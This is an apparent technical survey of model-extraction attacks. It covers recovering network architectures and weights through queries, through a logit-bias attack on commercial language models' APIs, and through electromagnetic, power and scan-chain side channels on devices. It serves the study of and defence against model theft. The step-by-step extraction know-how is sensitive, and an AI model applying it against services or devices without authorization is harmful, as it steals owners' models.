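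This proof establishes uniqueness but doesn't provide a method an attacker could use. It starts from the exact output at every real input and extends the function to complex inputs, which no service accepts. According to *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting*, Fefferman's technique gave no effective procedure for finding the parameters. The theorem also doesn't allow for rounding. Adding one neuron with an outgoing weight of 10<sup>−30</sup> produces a different network under the theorem, but the rounded answers would normally stay the same.

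In some simple cases, ReLU networks with different architectures give the same answers. The output of a ReLU is never negative, so an additional layer that copies every value and applies ReLU again makes the network deeper without changing any answer. Adding or removing a neuron that is never active also leaves every answer unchanged. Any theorem that a ReLU network's answers determine its architecture has to exclude such networks.

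### Counting neurons in a fully connected network

Rolnick and Körding (2019) proved such a theorem in *Reverse-Engineering Deep ReLU Networks* and turned it into a method. The method uses each neuron's boundary, which is the set of all its critical points. Rolnick and Körding showed that, except in a vanishingly small set of networks, a boundary bends exactly where it crosses the boundary of a neuron in an earlier layer. When two boundaries cross, the one that bends therefore belongs to the deeper neuron. If neither bends, both neurons are in the same layer.

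In the small network, the boundaries of neurons A and B, y = 2x + 1 and x + y = 2, cross at (1/3, 5/3) and both continue straight, so A and B share a layer. C's boundary bends where it meets B's, while B's stays straight, so C must be in a later layer. An attacker who knew nothing about the architecture would now know that the first layer has at least two neurons.

The attacker finds critical points by searching along long straight lines, as in the attacks on weights. The attacker then measures the direction of the boundary near each point, extends it as if it were straight, and sends queries around distant points on the extension. If the slope changes there too, the boundary is straight and the neuron belongs to the first layer. The number of different straight boundaries is the width of that layer. For the next layer, the attacker follows the remaining boundaries and sets aside any that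 bend at a point where they cross no known boundary, because these belong to deeper layers.

For a network with n<sub>in</sub> inputs, N neurons in total and n<sub>1</sub> neurons in the first layer, Rolnick and Körding expected the first layer to take a number of queries of the order of

$$n_{\text{in}}\,N\,\log n_1$$

If all the layers have the same width, this is only slightly more than the number of parameters. They recovered the first layer of networks with two to four layers, including classifiers of handwritten digits, and the second layer of two-layer networks. But in the first-layer experiments, they stopped the search once it had found the desired number of neurons. The experiments are good evidence that the method finds weights, but they don't test whether an attacker would know when every neuron had been found. The count is only a lower bound, because it leaves out any neuron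 whose boundary none of the lines has hit.

Neurons that hardly ever switch make this a practical problem. In *Navigating the Deep*, Liu and colleagues attacked a digit classifier with eight hidden layers of eight neurons, and only 57 of the 64 neurons were effective in the region they searched. They knew the widths beforehand, but an attacker who had to count the neurons would probably have found a smaller network than the real one. The copy can still work, because the next layer's weights can make up for a missing neuron that never switches, as in cross-layer extraction. In such cases the attacker recovers the architecture that the function uses, which can be smaller than the one stored on the device.

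Rolnick and Körding's theorem also requires the boundaries of every two connected neurons to cross somewhere. The boundaries of A and C never cross, since C is inactive wherever A is, so there is no bend from which to calculate the weight between them. In the experiments, the method sometimes failed to recover a small share of second-layer weights for reasons like this, but it recovered the rest correctly. The method fails when noise is added to the outputs. It would also need to be extended for networks with shortcuts, because each neuron could receive values from any earlier layer.

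In a September 2026 paper on convolutional networks of unknown architecture, a different team, Liu and colleagues, consider recovering fully connected widths a settled problem and cite four works in support. Three are Rolnick and Körding's paper, Daniely and Granot's work on three-layer ReLU networks, and an extended version of the hard-label attack by Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues. The most recent is *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Networks Without Known Architecture Assumption*, which Shen, Chen and colleagues released the same month.

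That attack could in principle reveal a layer's width, because when it sorts dual points by neuron, the number of groups should ideally equal the width. But the 2024 version of *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting* assumes that the attacker already knows the widths, and its experiment did not count the time needed for sorting. Comparing about a million dual points with one another would have taken weeks.

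### Reading a convolution from its zeros

Rolnick and Körding's method is impractical for convolutional networks because it would treat every position of a kernel as a separate neuron and can't handle max pooling. Liu and colleagues avoided both problems by using results that attacks on a convolutional network's weights already produce. From each critical point, such an attack computes a vector, normally one neuron's signature, with one entry for each input of the layer. In a convolution, this vector has the same pattern as a row of the small network's convolution matrix, with zeros everywhere except under the kernel.

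Take a 4×4 image whose pixels are numbered row by row:

$$\begin{pmatrix}0&1&2&3\\4&5&6&7\\8&9&10&11\\12&13&14&15\end{pmatrix}$$

If the vector from one critical point is non-zero only at positions 0, 1, 4 and 5, which form a 2×2 square in the top left corner, this suggests a 2×2 kernel. A second vector with non-zero entries at 1, 2, 5 and 6 shows the same square one pixel further right, so the stride is 1. With a stride of 2, the next square would cover 2, 3, 6 and 7. The distances between squares are multiples of the stride, so the attacker takes the smallest distance as the stride. This requires enough critical points to include two neighbouring squares.

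A neuron in a fully connected layer has non-zero weights for all 16 pixels, so Liu and colleagues classify a layer as convolutional if they find any vector whose non-zero entries don't span the whole input. The vector can come from a deeper layer, because a deeper convolution covers several overlapping squares of the attacked layer's input, while a fully connected layer covers all of it. The rule relies on the assumption that all the convolutions come before the fully connected layers.

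A square at the edge can mislead the attacker. A 3×3 kernel that hangs over the top left corner, with one row and one column on the padding, also leaves non-zero entries only at 0, 1, 4 and 5. Liu and colleagues therefore determine the kernel size from squares that don't touch the edge, which a larger image has in abundance, and return to the edges to look for padding. Suppose the kernel is

$$\begin{pmatrix}2&-1&3\\1&4&-2\\5&1&2\end{pmatrix}$$

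If the kernel's first column lies on padding, the attacker sees only the columns (−1, 4, 1) and (3, −2, 2). The right-hand column matches the kernel's last column, but the left-hand column doesn't match the kernel's first, (2, 1, 5). The edge has cut the kernel off, which can only happen if the layer uses padding.

The values also give the number of output channels, because each channel has its own kernel. In the 2×2 case, vectors with the entries (3, 1, 2, −1) and (6, 2, 4, −2) differ only by a factor of 2 and come from the same kernel. A vector with the entries (1, 1, −2, 3) must come from another kernel. The attacker groups the vectors by the ratios between their entries and counts the groups.

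### Ties, blocks and pooling

With max pooling, the slope of the output also changes when two values in a window tie for the maximum. At such a point the attack computes the difference between two copies of the kernel. If the kernel has the rows (3, 1) and (2, −1), and the tie is between neighbouring positions, the result is

$$\begin{pmatrix}3&1&0\\2&-1&0\end{pmatrix}-\begin{pmatrix}0&3&1\\0&2&-1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}3&-2&-1\\2&-3&1\end{pmatrix}$$

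The left-hand column is the kernel's first column, and the right-hand column is the kernel's last column with the signs reversed, so the attacker can check that the vector comes from a tie in this layer. One confirmed tie proves that the layer uses max pooling.

The largest distance between two tied positions, counted in steps of the convolution, is one less than the width of the pooling window. With 2×2 windows, tied positions are at most one step apart horizontally or vertically. The pooling stride is the spacing between the points where the widest ties begin. If these windows move two steps at a time, the first position can tie with the second and the third with the fourth, but the second never ties with the third, so horizontal ties begin two steps apart.

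Average pooling produces no ties because it is linear. To detect it, Liu and colleagues compute the next layer's vectors as if there were no pooling in between. An average over four values passes on a quarter of each, so a weight of 4 in the next layer appears as a 2×2 block of ones. Such blocks appear only if there is pooling. Their size gives the window, and the gaps or overlaps between them give the stride.

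The method also works with hard labels, because dual points lead to the same vectors as ordinary critical points. A handful of these vectors can be enough to recognise the size of a 5×5 kernel, whereas an attacker needs more than 25 ties per output channel to calculate the kernel itself from ties.

### How far the tests went

Liu and colleagues combined this method with two existing attacks on convolutional weights, one using logits and the other using hard labels. They tested it on a network with two convolutions and one fully connected hidden layer, and on a variant of LeNet-5 with two fully connected hidden layers. They recovered every architecture exactly, and the weights as accurately as the original attacks had.

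For the smaller network, the whole extraction from logits took about 1.5 million queries and 159 seconds. Recovering the architecture took about 214,000 of those queries and 17 of those seconds. The attack on the weights needed the same 214,000 queries anyway, so recovering the architecture added none to the total.

These networks all had 5×5 kernels, a stride of 1, no padding and 2×2 max pooling, and differed only in their number of channels. To test more settings, Liu and colleagues built a digit classifier with three different convolutions. Using logits and 700 critical points per layer, they correctly recovered everything in this table.

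| Setting | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel | 3×3 | 5×5 | 3×3 |
| Stride | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Padding | Yes | Yes | No |
| Output channels | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Pooling | None | Average, 2×2, stride 2 | Max, 3×3, stride 2 |

The variety is convincing, but the network is tiny. It has about 800 parameters, judging by its layer sizes, and only six kernels, whereas a single layer of VGG-16 has at least 64. With more kernels, the attacker has more groups to tell apart and more chances to miss one.

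The attacker knows the input and output sizes but nothing about the layers in between. As is usual for query attacks, the method assumes that the attacker can submit any input, the arithmetic is 64-bit, and every activation function is ReLU. Recognising a zero should require less precision than calculating a weight to many digits, so the method may tolerate more rounding than the attacks it builds on, but Liu and colleagues didn't test this.

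They also assume a plain sequence of convolutions, each with a ReLU and possibly pooling, followed by fully connected layers. This excludes ResNet's shortcuts and MobileNet's depthwise convolutions. Kernels have to be square, although the zeros would in principle distinguish a 1×4 kernel from a 2×2 one. The 1×4 kernel would cover positions 0, 1, 2 and 3 of the small image, while the 2×2 kernel would cover positions 0, 1, 4 and 5. Horváth and colleagues found the two nearly identical in an electromagnetic trace.

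Attackers can still recover the architecture of much larger networks from traces than from queries. Kurian and colleagues used traces to recover the layers of image networks that companies deploy, including one with 242 layers. But queries reveal the stride, padding and type of pooling, which Joud and colleagues could not determine from their traces.

An attacker with a trace can learn the whole architecture before recovering any weights, but an attacker with only queries must recover the architecture and weights together, because computing the vectors for each layer requires the weights of all earlier layers. Liu and colleagues' method can therefore go no deeper than the weight attack it is combined with. They mention a recent attack on deeper, VGG-style networks that assumes a known architecture, but they did not combine their method with it.

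### The width of a commercial language model

None of this works on commercial large language models. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka et al., 2024) lists the obstacles. These models take tokens as input, so an attacker can't make tiny changes to the input. They contain attention and normalisation layers, use activation functions other than ReLU, and return answers of limited precision. They are also orders of magnitude larger than any network that earlier attacks had extracted.

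The researchers therefore started from the other end. A language model's last layer turns a list of h internal numbers, its hidden state, into one logit for each of the l tokens in its vocabulary. If W is the matrix of this layer, with l rows and h columns, and g(p) is the hidden state after the prompt p, the logits are

$$z(p)=W\,g(p)$$

The vocabulary is much larger than the hidden state. The public model LLaMA 7B has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and a hidden state of 4,096 numbers, so its logits can vary in only 4,096 independent directions, however many prompts someone tries.

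Suppose a toy model has three tokens and a hidden state (a, b), and its logits are a, b and a + b. Three prompts might give (1, 2, 3), (2, 0, 2) and (4, 4, 8). The third answer is twice the first plus the second, and every further answer is also a combination of the first two. The attacker concludes that the hidden state has two numbers. In a real model, rounding introduces small errors, so the answers don't combine exactly. Carlini and colleagues therefore calculated the singular values of the collected answers, which measure how much the answers vary in each direction, and looked for the point where these values drop sharply.

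For five of six public models, the estimate was off by at most one. For the sixth, GPT-2 Small, the estimate was 757, although the model's hidden state has 768 numbers. The researchers found that the model uses only 757 dimensions, so here too the answers revealed the effective architecture rather than the nominal one.

The same calculation yields the last layer itself, up to multiplication by an unknown h × h matrix. An outsider can't remove that uncertainty completely, because multiplying the layer by some of these matrices and adjusting the rest of the model to match would leave every answer unchanged. In LLaMA 7B this layer has about 131 million weights, or 2% of the model. The attack gives the model's width but not the number of layers or any of the weights inside them.

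Commercial services did not return all the logits. OpenAI's interface gave only the most likely tokens' log probabilities, which are logits shifted by a common amount. But it let customers add a bias to the logits of up to 300 chosen tokens. A customer could use this to push a token into the list of likely tokens, then subtract the known bias from the result. With enough such queries, the researchers reconstructed the full set of logits for one prompt after another.

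"Stealing Part of a Production Language Model" extracted the entire last layer of two OpenAI models, ada and babbage, for less than 20 US dollars, and found that their hidden states contain 1,024 and 2,048 numbers respectively. It also determined the exact size of gpt-3.5-turbo's hidden state for under 200 dollars, and estimated that extracting that model's last layer would cost less than 2,000 dollars in queries. OpenAI had approved the extraction beforehand and helped confirm that it worked. OpenAI and Google, whose PaLM-2 was also vulnerable, then changed their interfaces to block the attack or make it more expensive.

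## What do measurements of the device add to queries?

A change in the slope of a network's output shows that a neuron has switched on or off, but the output doesn't directly show which one. An attacker who holds the device may be able to watch each neuron switch. The chip computes every neuron's ReLU in turn, and its power use and electromagnetic emission depend on whether the result is zero or positive. Whether the result is zero or positive is much easier to read from a trace than the value of a weight. The attacker can use this information to find a chosen neuron's critical points and then calculate the weights with the same algebra as the query attacks.

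Coqueret, Carbone and colleagues (2024), in *A Divide-and-Conquer Strategy for Hard-Label Extraction of Deep Neural Networks*, developed this combination for microcontrollers. (The paper took this title for its publication in 2026. The preprint had the title *A Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Extraction of Non-Fully Connected Deep Neural Networks*.)

### A ReLU that always takes the same time

The simplest ReLU program checks whether a number is positive and then follows one of two paths, which can differ in duration. Researchers had already used such timing differences to identify activation functions and even to recover parts of weights. In 2021 Maji, Banerjee and Chandrakasan recommended a version that carries out the same instructions for every number. X-Cube-AI, the software that the chip maker STMicroelectronics offers for running neural networks on its microcontrollers, contains a ReLU of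 this kind:

$$\text{ReLU}(z)=\text{NOT}(z\gg 31)\ \text{AND}\ z$$

Here z is a 32-bit number whose first bit is 1 if the number is negative. The operation z ≫ 31 copies this bit into all 32 places. NOT reverses every bit, which produces a mask, and AND keeps only those bits of z where the mask has a 1. With 8-bit whole numbers, the steps look like this:

| Step | z = 5 | z = −5 |
|---|---|---|
| The number in binary | 00000101 | 11111011 |
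| First bit copied into every place | 00000000 | 11111111 |
| Every bit reversed (the mask) | 11111111 | 00000000 |
| Number AND mask | 00000101, or 5 | 00000000, or 0 |

The operations in both columns take the same time, so timing them doesn't reveal whether a neuron is active. But in the 32-bit version, the mask is 32 ones for an active neuron and 32 zeros for an inactive one, which is the largest possible difference in Hamming weight between two 32-bit numbers. The protection against timing attacks therefore leaves a strong signal that can be measured in the chip's emission.

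Coqueret and colleagues tested this signal with 10,000 electromagnetic traces and 12 neurons. They correctly identified a neuron's state from a single trace 85.9% of the time. Their recordings included a marker showing when the ReLU ran. A real attacker would have to find that moment in the trace, which the researchers consider easy because the ReLU looks different from the multiplications before it.

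### From two groups of traces to a critical point

The attack has three stages. In the first, the attacker runs the network on random inputs, records the emission during the ReLU and sorts the recordings into two groups with k-means. K-means starts with two provisional centres, assigns each recording to the nearer one, moves each centre to the average of its group, and repeats the last two steps until the groups stop changing. To read a neuron's state later, the attacker makes a new recording and checks which centre is closer. The same two centres work for all neurons if the chip uses the same ReLU code throughout.

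This requires no profiling on a second device, because the attacker only needs to know whether two recordings belong to the same group, not which group contains the active neurons.

The attacker then looks for two inputs that put the chosen neuron in different states and repeatedly halves the distance between them. Neuron A in the small network computes 2x − y + 1. With x = 0, it is in one state at y = 0 and in the other at y = 3. At the midpoint, y = 1.5, it is in the same state as at 3, so the switch lies between 0 and 1.5. At 0.75 it is in the same state as at 0, so the switch lies between 0.75 and 1.5. Continuing in this way leads to the critical point (0, 1). Shrinking an interval of length L<sub>0</sub> to length Δ takes

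$$\log_2\frac{L_0}{\Delta}$$

halvings. In Coqueret and colleagues' set-up, each critical point took about 40 readings on average.

This search doesn't use the network's answers, so the attacker doesn't have to measure slopes or see logits or 64-bit outputs. Unlike the search in hard-label query attacks, it doesn't depend on the decision boundary, because a trace shows the state of any neuron on any input.

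### Each layer as a separate problem

In the second stage, the attacker calculates each neuron's weights and bias from its critical points, using the same kind of equations as in the query attacks. A neuron with n inputs requires at least n points. Because the search leaves a small gap between each point and the true boundary, the equations don't agree perfectly. The attacker therefore finds the neuron's signature by least squares, choosing the values that minimize the sum of the squared errors.

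The inputs in these equations are the numbers the attacker sends for the first layer, and the previous layer's outputs for every later layer. The attacker can calculate those outputs after recovering the previous layer's weights, and so can treat a deep network as a series of one-layer networks. In each layer, a neuron's sum is a linear function of known inputs, and the trace shows whether that sum is positive, regardless of what later layers do with it.

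Measuring the device also removes the sorting problem in the query attacks. Each ReLU's place in the trace identifies its neuron, so the attacker can't merge signatures from different layers by mistake and can check that no neuron is missing.

### One guess for a whole layer's signs

The third stage finds each neuron's active side. Coqueret and colleagues reduce the possible combinations of signs in a layer to two by comparing the recordings of different neurons in the layer for the same input. Two neurons in the same group are either both active or both inactive. After aligning all the neurons this way, the attacker only has to find out which of the two groups is active.

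The next layer provides the answer. Suppose it contains a neuron D that computes A + B − 2, where neuron B has the sum x + y − 2. D has critical points at (0, −1), (1, 2) and (0, 4). If the attacker guesses correctly, the calculated outputs of A and B at these points are

$$(2,0),\quad(1,1),\quad(0,2)$$

and all three lie on the line A + B = 2. If the guess is wrong, the attacker applies ReLU to the negative of each sum and gets

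$$(0,3),\quad(0,0),\quad(3,0)$$

No straight line passes through these three points, and even the best fit by least squares leaves a large error, or residual. The attacker therefore tries both guesses and keeps the one with the smaller residual. This takes no extra queries, because the attacker needs the critical points anyway to find D's weights.

### Convolutions, pooling and stuck neurons

MobileNets alternate between depth-wise convolutions and 1×1 convolutions, which combine the channels. Each position of a kernel is a neuron with its own ReLU, so the attacker can read that neuron's state like any other's. For a 3×3 depth-wise kernel, only nine inputs matter, so nine critical points are enough. Batch normalisation, the rescaling step between a convolution and its ReLU, is linear, so it merges with the weights.

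Pooling has no weights, so if it comes directly after a ReLU, the attacker calculates its output from the outputs already known and continues with the next layer. Measurements have the clearest advantage over queries when the network uses max pooling. Coqueret and colleagues trained a small network with and without it. The decision boundary of the network without pooling bent only where it crossed a neuron's critical line. With max pooling, the bends no longer matched those lines, because the pooling can discard the value of the neuron that switched.

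The experiment on a complete network was less demanding because the network's only pooling was average pooling immediately before the last layer, where the attack doesn't search for critical points. Coqueret and colleagues have therefore not shown that the search works beyond a pooling layer, though nothing in the method appears to prevent it. Query attacks have also improved on pooling layers since the 2024 preprint. Li and colleagues, for example, need only hard labels to extract convolutional networks with average pooling.

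Neurons that almost never switch, which Ito and colleagues identified as a serious obstacle for query attacks, are a problem here too. With device access, the attacker can at least tell which neurons these are, and whether they stay active or inactive, by comparing their recordings with those of a neuron in the previous layer. The attacker can ignore the always-inactive neurons and recover the weights of the always-active ones from the next layer's equations, much as in cross-layer extraction. Only the bias of an always-active neuron needs its own critical point.

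Coqueret and colleagues also describe neurons with an input that is almost always zero. Such a neuron does switch, but few of its critical points provide information about the weight on that input. Finding enough informative points can take up to ten times as many queries as for an ordinary neuron. In the largest network they tested, most of the difficult neurons were of this kind.

### Results with perfect readings

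Coqueret and colleagues applied the method to two networks that nobody had extracted before. Both classify CIFAR-10 photographs.

| Network | Parameters | Queries | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortened MobileNet V1 | 5,234 | About 397,000 (2<sup>18.6</sup>) | 88.4% |
| Fully connected, hidden layers of 512, 256 and 64 | 1,721,802 | About 67 million (2<sup>26</sup>) | 93.2% |

The fully connected network has nearly twice as many parameters as the largest one in earlier work, a 935,370-parameter classifier that Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues attacked using hard labels. The number of queries is close to what the method should need, since the attacker needs roughly one critical point per parameter, and 1.7 million points at 40 readings each make 69 million. The MobileNet is the more interesting target because it has 12 layers, but it is tiny, and over half of its parameters are in the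 last pair of convolutions and the output layer.

Most of the disagreement between copy and original comes from that output layer. It has no ReLU and therefore no critical points, so Coqueret and colleagues trained it on random inputs and the labels the original gave them. When they combined the eleven recovered layers of the MobileNet with the original's last layer, fidelity rose from 88.4% to 99.56%. Canales-Martínez and Santos calculate a last layer from points on the decision boundary. According to Coqueret and colleagues, copies made this way agree with the original on every label, but nobody has combined the two methods.

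The hidden layers were accurate enough, even though small errors grew from layer to layer. In the 32-bit MobileNet, the largest weight error grew from about 0.000002 in the first layer to about 0.05 in the last hidden layer. With 64 bits, the largest error in the last hidden layer was only about 0.00003.

Measurements did not always reduce the number of queries. On the digit classifier with 100,480 parameters that Carlini and colleagues extracted in 2020, this attack took about 6.4 million queries instead of 3 million, but the largest error in the hidden layer fell from around a billionth to less than a trillionth. On four networks with two or three hidden layers, the attack took 13% to 65% fewer queries than the earlier one.

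### The price of a wrong reading

In all these extractions, Coqueret and colleagues simulated the readings and assumed they were all correct. In the electromagnetic measurements, a single trace gave the wrong state 14.1% of the time. One wrong reading is enough to put a critical point in the wrong place. If the attacker misreads neuron A at y = 1.5 in the earlier example, the search continues between 1.5 and 3, where A never switches. Even if all later readings are correct, the search ends at y = 1.5, and the resulting equation is false.

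The chance that all 40 readings for one critical point are correct is

$$0.859^{40}\approx 0.002$$

so only about one point in 500 would be usable. Repeating each reading helps. If the errors are independent, a majority vote over 13 traces is right 99.9% of the time, which matches the number of traces that Coqueret and colleagues give for this success rate. Then 96.1% of the critical points are correct.

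Recording each of the MobileNet's 397,000 queries 13 times would produce about 5.2 million traces, and about 400 readings would still be wrong. To get the expected number of wrong readings below one, the attacker would have to record each query 29 times, for a total of 11.5 million traces. The fully connected network would need about 870 million traces at 13 recordings per query. At an illustrative rate of ten recordings a second, 5.2 million traces take six days and 870 million take nearly three years. Unlike in correlation power analysis, the attacker can't make all the recordings in advance, because each input in the search depends on the previous reading.

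Coqueret and colleagues suggest tolerating some bad points instead. The attacker would collect more points than necessary, solve the equations for random subsets and look for a solution that fits most of the points. They did not test this. It should work well for a 3×3 depth-wise kernel, since nine random points are all correct about 70% of the time. A first-layer neuron in the fully connected network has 3,072 inputs, so each subset would need 3,072 points, and about 120 of them would be wrong. The chance of picking a subset with no bad points is around 1 in 10<sup>53</sup>. For wide layers, the attacker would therefore need much more reliable readings or a different way to reject bad points.

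The published fidelities therefore assume perfect readings. The measurements are evidence that a ReLU's state leaks from this microcontroller, but nobody has yet extracted either network from real traces. The chip also processes neurons one at a time, and Coqueret and colleagues expect the signal to be harder to use on graphics processors and FPGAs, which process many at once. They did not test networks with low-precision integer weights.

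### Intel's power counters

An attacker may be able to read the same on/off states without a probe. In *Deep-learning Model Extraction through Software-based Power Side-channel* (2023), Zhang, Ding and Fei used the energy counters that Intel processors make available to software. The network ran inside an SGX enclave, a part of the processor meant to keep code and data secret even from the operating system. The attacker controlled the operating system and knew the architecture and the software framework.

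The ReLU in Intel's widely used oneDNN library returns a positive number unchanged and multiplies a negative one by a constant, usually zero. These two paths use different amounts of energy, but the energy counter updates only about every 50 microseconds, far too slowly to measure a single ReLU. However, the operating system can interrupt the enclave so that it keeps repeating the same instruction, and the difference was visible after 10 million repetitions. A single reading gave the wrong state for 7% of active neurons and 10% of inactive ones.

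Zhang and colleagues report an error rate of 0.1% after averaging three readings, lower than the rate of about 1% expected from three independent readings with Gaussian noise.

Their attacker also sees the network's numerical outputs, so each query reveals more. The attacker finds two nearby inputs between which only one neuron switches, and measures the slopes of the outputs at both. If a network has two outputs and their slopes change by 6 and −2, the neuron's outgoing weights are in the ratio 3 to −1. A single pair of inputs thus reveals all of a neuron's connections to the outputs. The attack on a fully connected network recovers the weights from the last layer to the first, and then the biases from the first layer to the last. For convolutions followed by pooling, Zhang and colleagues return to critical points and start with the first layer.

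Recovering a network with three hidden layers and 1,110 parameters took about 2,000 queries, less than 1% of the number Carlini and colleagues needed. Recovering LeNet-5, which has 44,426 parameters in this version, took at most 122,000. The copy agreed with the original on all 10,000 test images.

Most of the attacker's work is in measuring the device, which the number of queries doesn't capture. Zhang and colleagues separated active from inactive neurons at 1,348 joules per reading, which takes about 20 seconds at the 65-watt power rating of their Intel i7-7700 processor. On each query, the attacker has to check that no other neuron has switched. Their smallest digit classifier has 32 hidden neurons, so a query would take over half an hour with three readings per neuron. The roughly 1,700 queries they give as the minimum for that network would then take more than a month. LeNet-5 has thousands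 of neurons and would take far longer.

### Reading values through the test port

Many chips have a scan chain, which links their internal registers so that a tester can stop the chip and read out the registers' contents. *Stealing Neural Network Models through the Scan Chain* (Potluri and Aysu, 2021) considers an attacker who works for a chip-testing company and has found the position of the relevant register by reverse engineering. This attacker can read a neuron's actual output after the ReLU.

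The mathematics becomes much simpler. Neuron A outputs 3 for the inputs (1, 0) and 4 for (1.5, 0). The output rose by 1 while the first input rose by 0.5, so the first weight is 2. Subtracting 2 × 1 from the first output leaves the bias, 1. These are the weight and bias as stored, including their scale.

To measure a weight in the second layer, the attacker needs an input that activates only the first-layer neuron whose output that weight multiplies. Potluri and Aysu write this condition as a set of linear inequalities and use a standard solver to find the input. If the weight and the bias are both negative, the second-layer neuron would output zero and the attacker would learn nothing. In that case, they also activate another first-layer neuron with a known positive weight, strongly enough to keep the output above zero.

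They extracted fully connected networks with up to 100,480 parameters. The largest took about 43,000 queries, and the biggest error in any parameter was around 2 × 10<sup>−15</sup>, close to the limit of 64-bit arithmetic. But they ran the attack on a software simulation of an accelerator, not on a physical chip.

| | Coqueret and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues | Potluri and Aysu |
|---|---|---|---|
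| What the attacker reads | Whether each neuron is active | Whether each neuron is active | Each neuron's output value |
| Access | Electromagnetic probe near the chip | Control of the operating system | Test port and knowledge of the chip's registers |
| Network's answers | Hard labels | Numerical outputs | Last layer read through the port |
| Wrong readings | 14.1% per trace, but none in the simulated extractions | 7–10% per reading, 0.1% after three | None in the simulation |
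| Largest network | 1.7 million parameters | 100,480 parameters | 100,480 parameters |

### The architecture is given

In all three attacks, the attacker knows the architecture from the start. Potluri and Aysu assume that it is public or that another attack has already revealed it. Coqueret and colleagues make the same assumption about MobileNet's layers, so their 88.4% measures the recovery of 5,234 numbers whose positions in the network were known.

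If the attacker assumed the wrong stride or padding, they would combine correct on/off readings with the wrong pixels. The resulting equations would usually be inconsistent, so the residual that reveals a wrong sign might also reveal a wrong architecture. Coqueret and colleagues did not try this.

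## Which attacks have gone from an unknown network to a working copy?

Few attackers have recovered both the architecture and the weights of the same network. Horváth and colleagues' 2024 survey of physical attacks includes eleven that recovered weights, but seven of those started from a known architecture. The other four targeted microcontrollers and FPGAs. Attackers have copied much larger networks by directly reading a network's data as it travels between parts of a computer.

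### Layer by layer on a microcontroller

In *CSI NN* (2019), Batina, Bhasin and colleagues attacked an 8-bit chip and a 32-bit Cortex-M3, a common microcontroller. The attacker knows the input size, feeds the network random inputs, sees its answers and records the chip's electromagnetic emission. The researchers opened the chips' packages to get a clearer signal, though they argue that a better antenna would also work.

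The attack recovers both the architecture and the weights of one layer before moving to the next. Each neuron appears in the trace as a run of multiplications followed by an activation function, so the attacker can count the neurons. The attacker recovers each neuron's weights with correlation power analysis and identifies the activation function by how long it takes to run. The attacker can then calculate the inputs to the next layer and repeat the process with the same traces.

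On the 8-bit chip, Batina and colleagues timed each activation function on 2,000 random inputs.

| Function | Shortest (microseconds) | Average | Longest |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 5.9 | 6.0 | 6.1 |
| Tanh | 52 | 185 | 211 |
| Sigmoid | 152 | 189 | 222 |
| Softmax | 724 | 814 | 877 |

Tanh and sigmoid take similar amounts of time on average, but tanh sometimes finishes in a third of sigmoid's shortest time. An attacker who times many inputs can therefore tell them apart.

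The boundary between two fully connected layers is harder to see, because neurons on both sides of it look alike. To find it, Batina and colleagues recovered each neuron's weights twice, once assuming that it received the same inputs as the neurons before it, and once assuming that it received those neurons' outputs. The wrong assumption gives a lower correlation.

In the twelve-parameter network, the third neuron is the output, which comes after A and B and multiplies A's result by 3. If the values entering A and B are (2, 0) in one run and (2, 4) in another, A outputs 5 and 1. The chip then computes 15 and 3, which are 1111 and 11 in binary and have Hamming weights of 4 and 2. An attacker who assumes the third neuron is in the same layer as A multiplies each candidate weight by the first input, which is 2 in both runs. The attacker therefore predicts the same power for both runs whatever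 the candidate, which contradicts the measurements. An attacker who assumes it is in the next layer and tries a weight of 3 predicts the correct Hamming weights, 4 and 2.

Batina and colleagues limited the search to weights between −5 and 5 in steps of 0.01, or about 1,000 candidates. In a finer search for a weight of 0.89, the best candidate was 0.890625. They counted this as a success because such a small error hardly affects the network. Recovering a single weight took up to about 1,000 traces on the 8-bit chip and roughly twice as many on the Cortex-M3.

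They then copied three trained networks on the Cortex-M3.

| Network | Structure | Accuracy of original | Accuracy of copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier for side-channel traces | Hidden layers of 50, 30, 20 and 50 | 60.9% | 60.87% |
| Digit classifier | Four hidden layers of 200 | 98.16% | 98.15% |
| CIFAR-10 classifier | Three convolutions, three pooling layers, one fully connected layer | 78.47% | 78.11% |

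The digit classifier has 278,800 weights, judging by its layer sizes. The recovered weights had an average error of about 0.0025. The CIFAR-10 classifier used 8-bit integers. Its weights took about 50,000 traces to recover, or about 10,000 if the chip shortened each product to 8 bits before storing it.

### How complete was the copy?

Batina and colleagues describe their result as full reverse engineering. Their formula for a neuron includes a bias, but they describe no step for recovering it. An attacker who ignores a bias calculates the wrong inputs for the next layer. The copies were still nearly as accurate as the originals, so the networks may have had no significant biases, or the researchers may have obtained the biases in a step they did not describe. Joud and colleagues later found biases much harder to recover than weights.

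The results also give accuracy rather than fidelity, so the digit classifier and its copy could still disagree on up to 3.69% of images.

Later researchers rate the attack by Batina and colleagues lower than its reported results suggest. Qaiss and colleagues list it among attacks that recovered only a few weights from shallow layers of small networks. Horváth and colleagues write that researchers had previously taken success on the first layer as a sign that whole networks could be recovered. Neither description fits easily with the attack's accurate copy of a network with four hidden layers. But Batina and colleagues showed detailed correlations only for individual weights. For whole networks they gave only the accuracy and, in one case, an average error, so it is unclear how many weights were wrong in each layer. Their largest network also had about a fortieth as many weights as ResNet-18,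 and it ran on a chip without protection against side channels.

### Networks with one-bit weights

Binarized networks restrict each weight to +1 or −1, which lets small chips replace multiplication with a comparison of bits. The restriction also helps an attacker, because a 3×3 kernel has only 2<sup>9</sup> = 512 possible settings and no neighbouring candidates give almost the same sum.

DeepEM, which Yu and colleagues published in 2020, attacked binarized networks on an FPGA. It first identified the layer types from the electromagnetic trace, then used them to infer the remaining settings, assuming that all convolutions had kernels of the same size. Horváth and colleagues class it as an attack on the architecture only.

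In *Extraction of Binarized Neural Network Architecture and Secret Parameters Using Side-Channel Information*, Ito, Homma and colleagues (2021) targeted the weights as well as the architecture. They attacked hardware that open-source and commercial design tools had generated automatically. To find the kernel size, they used a t-test, which checks whether two groups of measurements differ by more than chance. Only the input values under the kernel affect the signal at a given moment, so the test can show how far the kernel reaches. Horváth and colleagues report that the attack recovered the weights with 100% accuracy. They also criticize most researchers for recovering only a first layer, but exempt attacks on binarized networks from this criticism.

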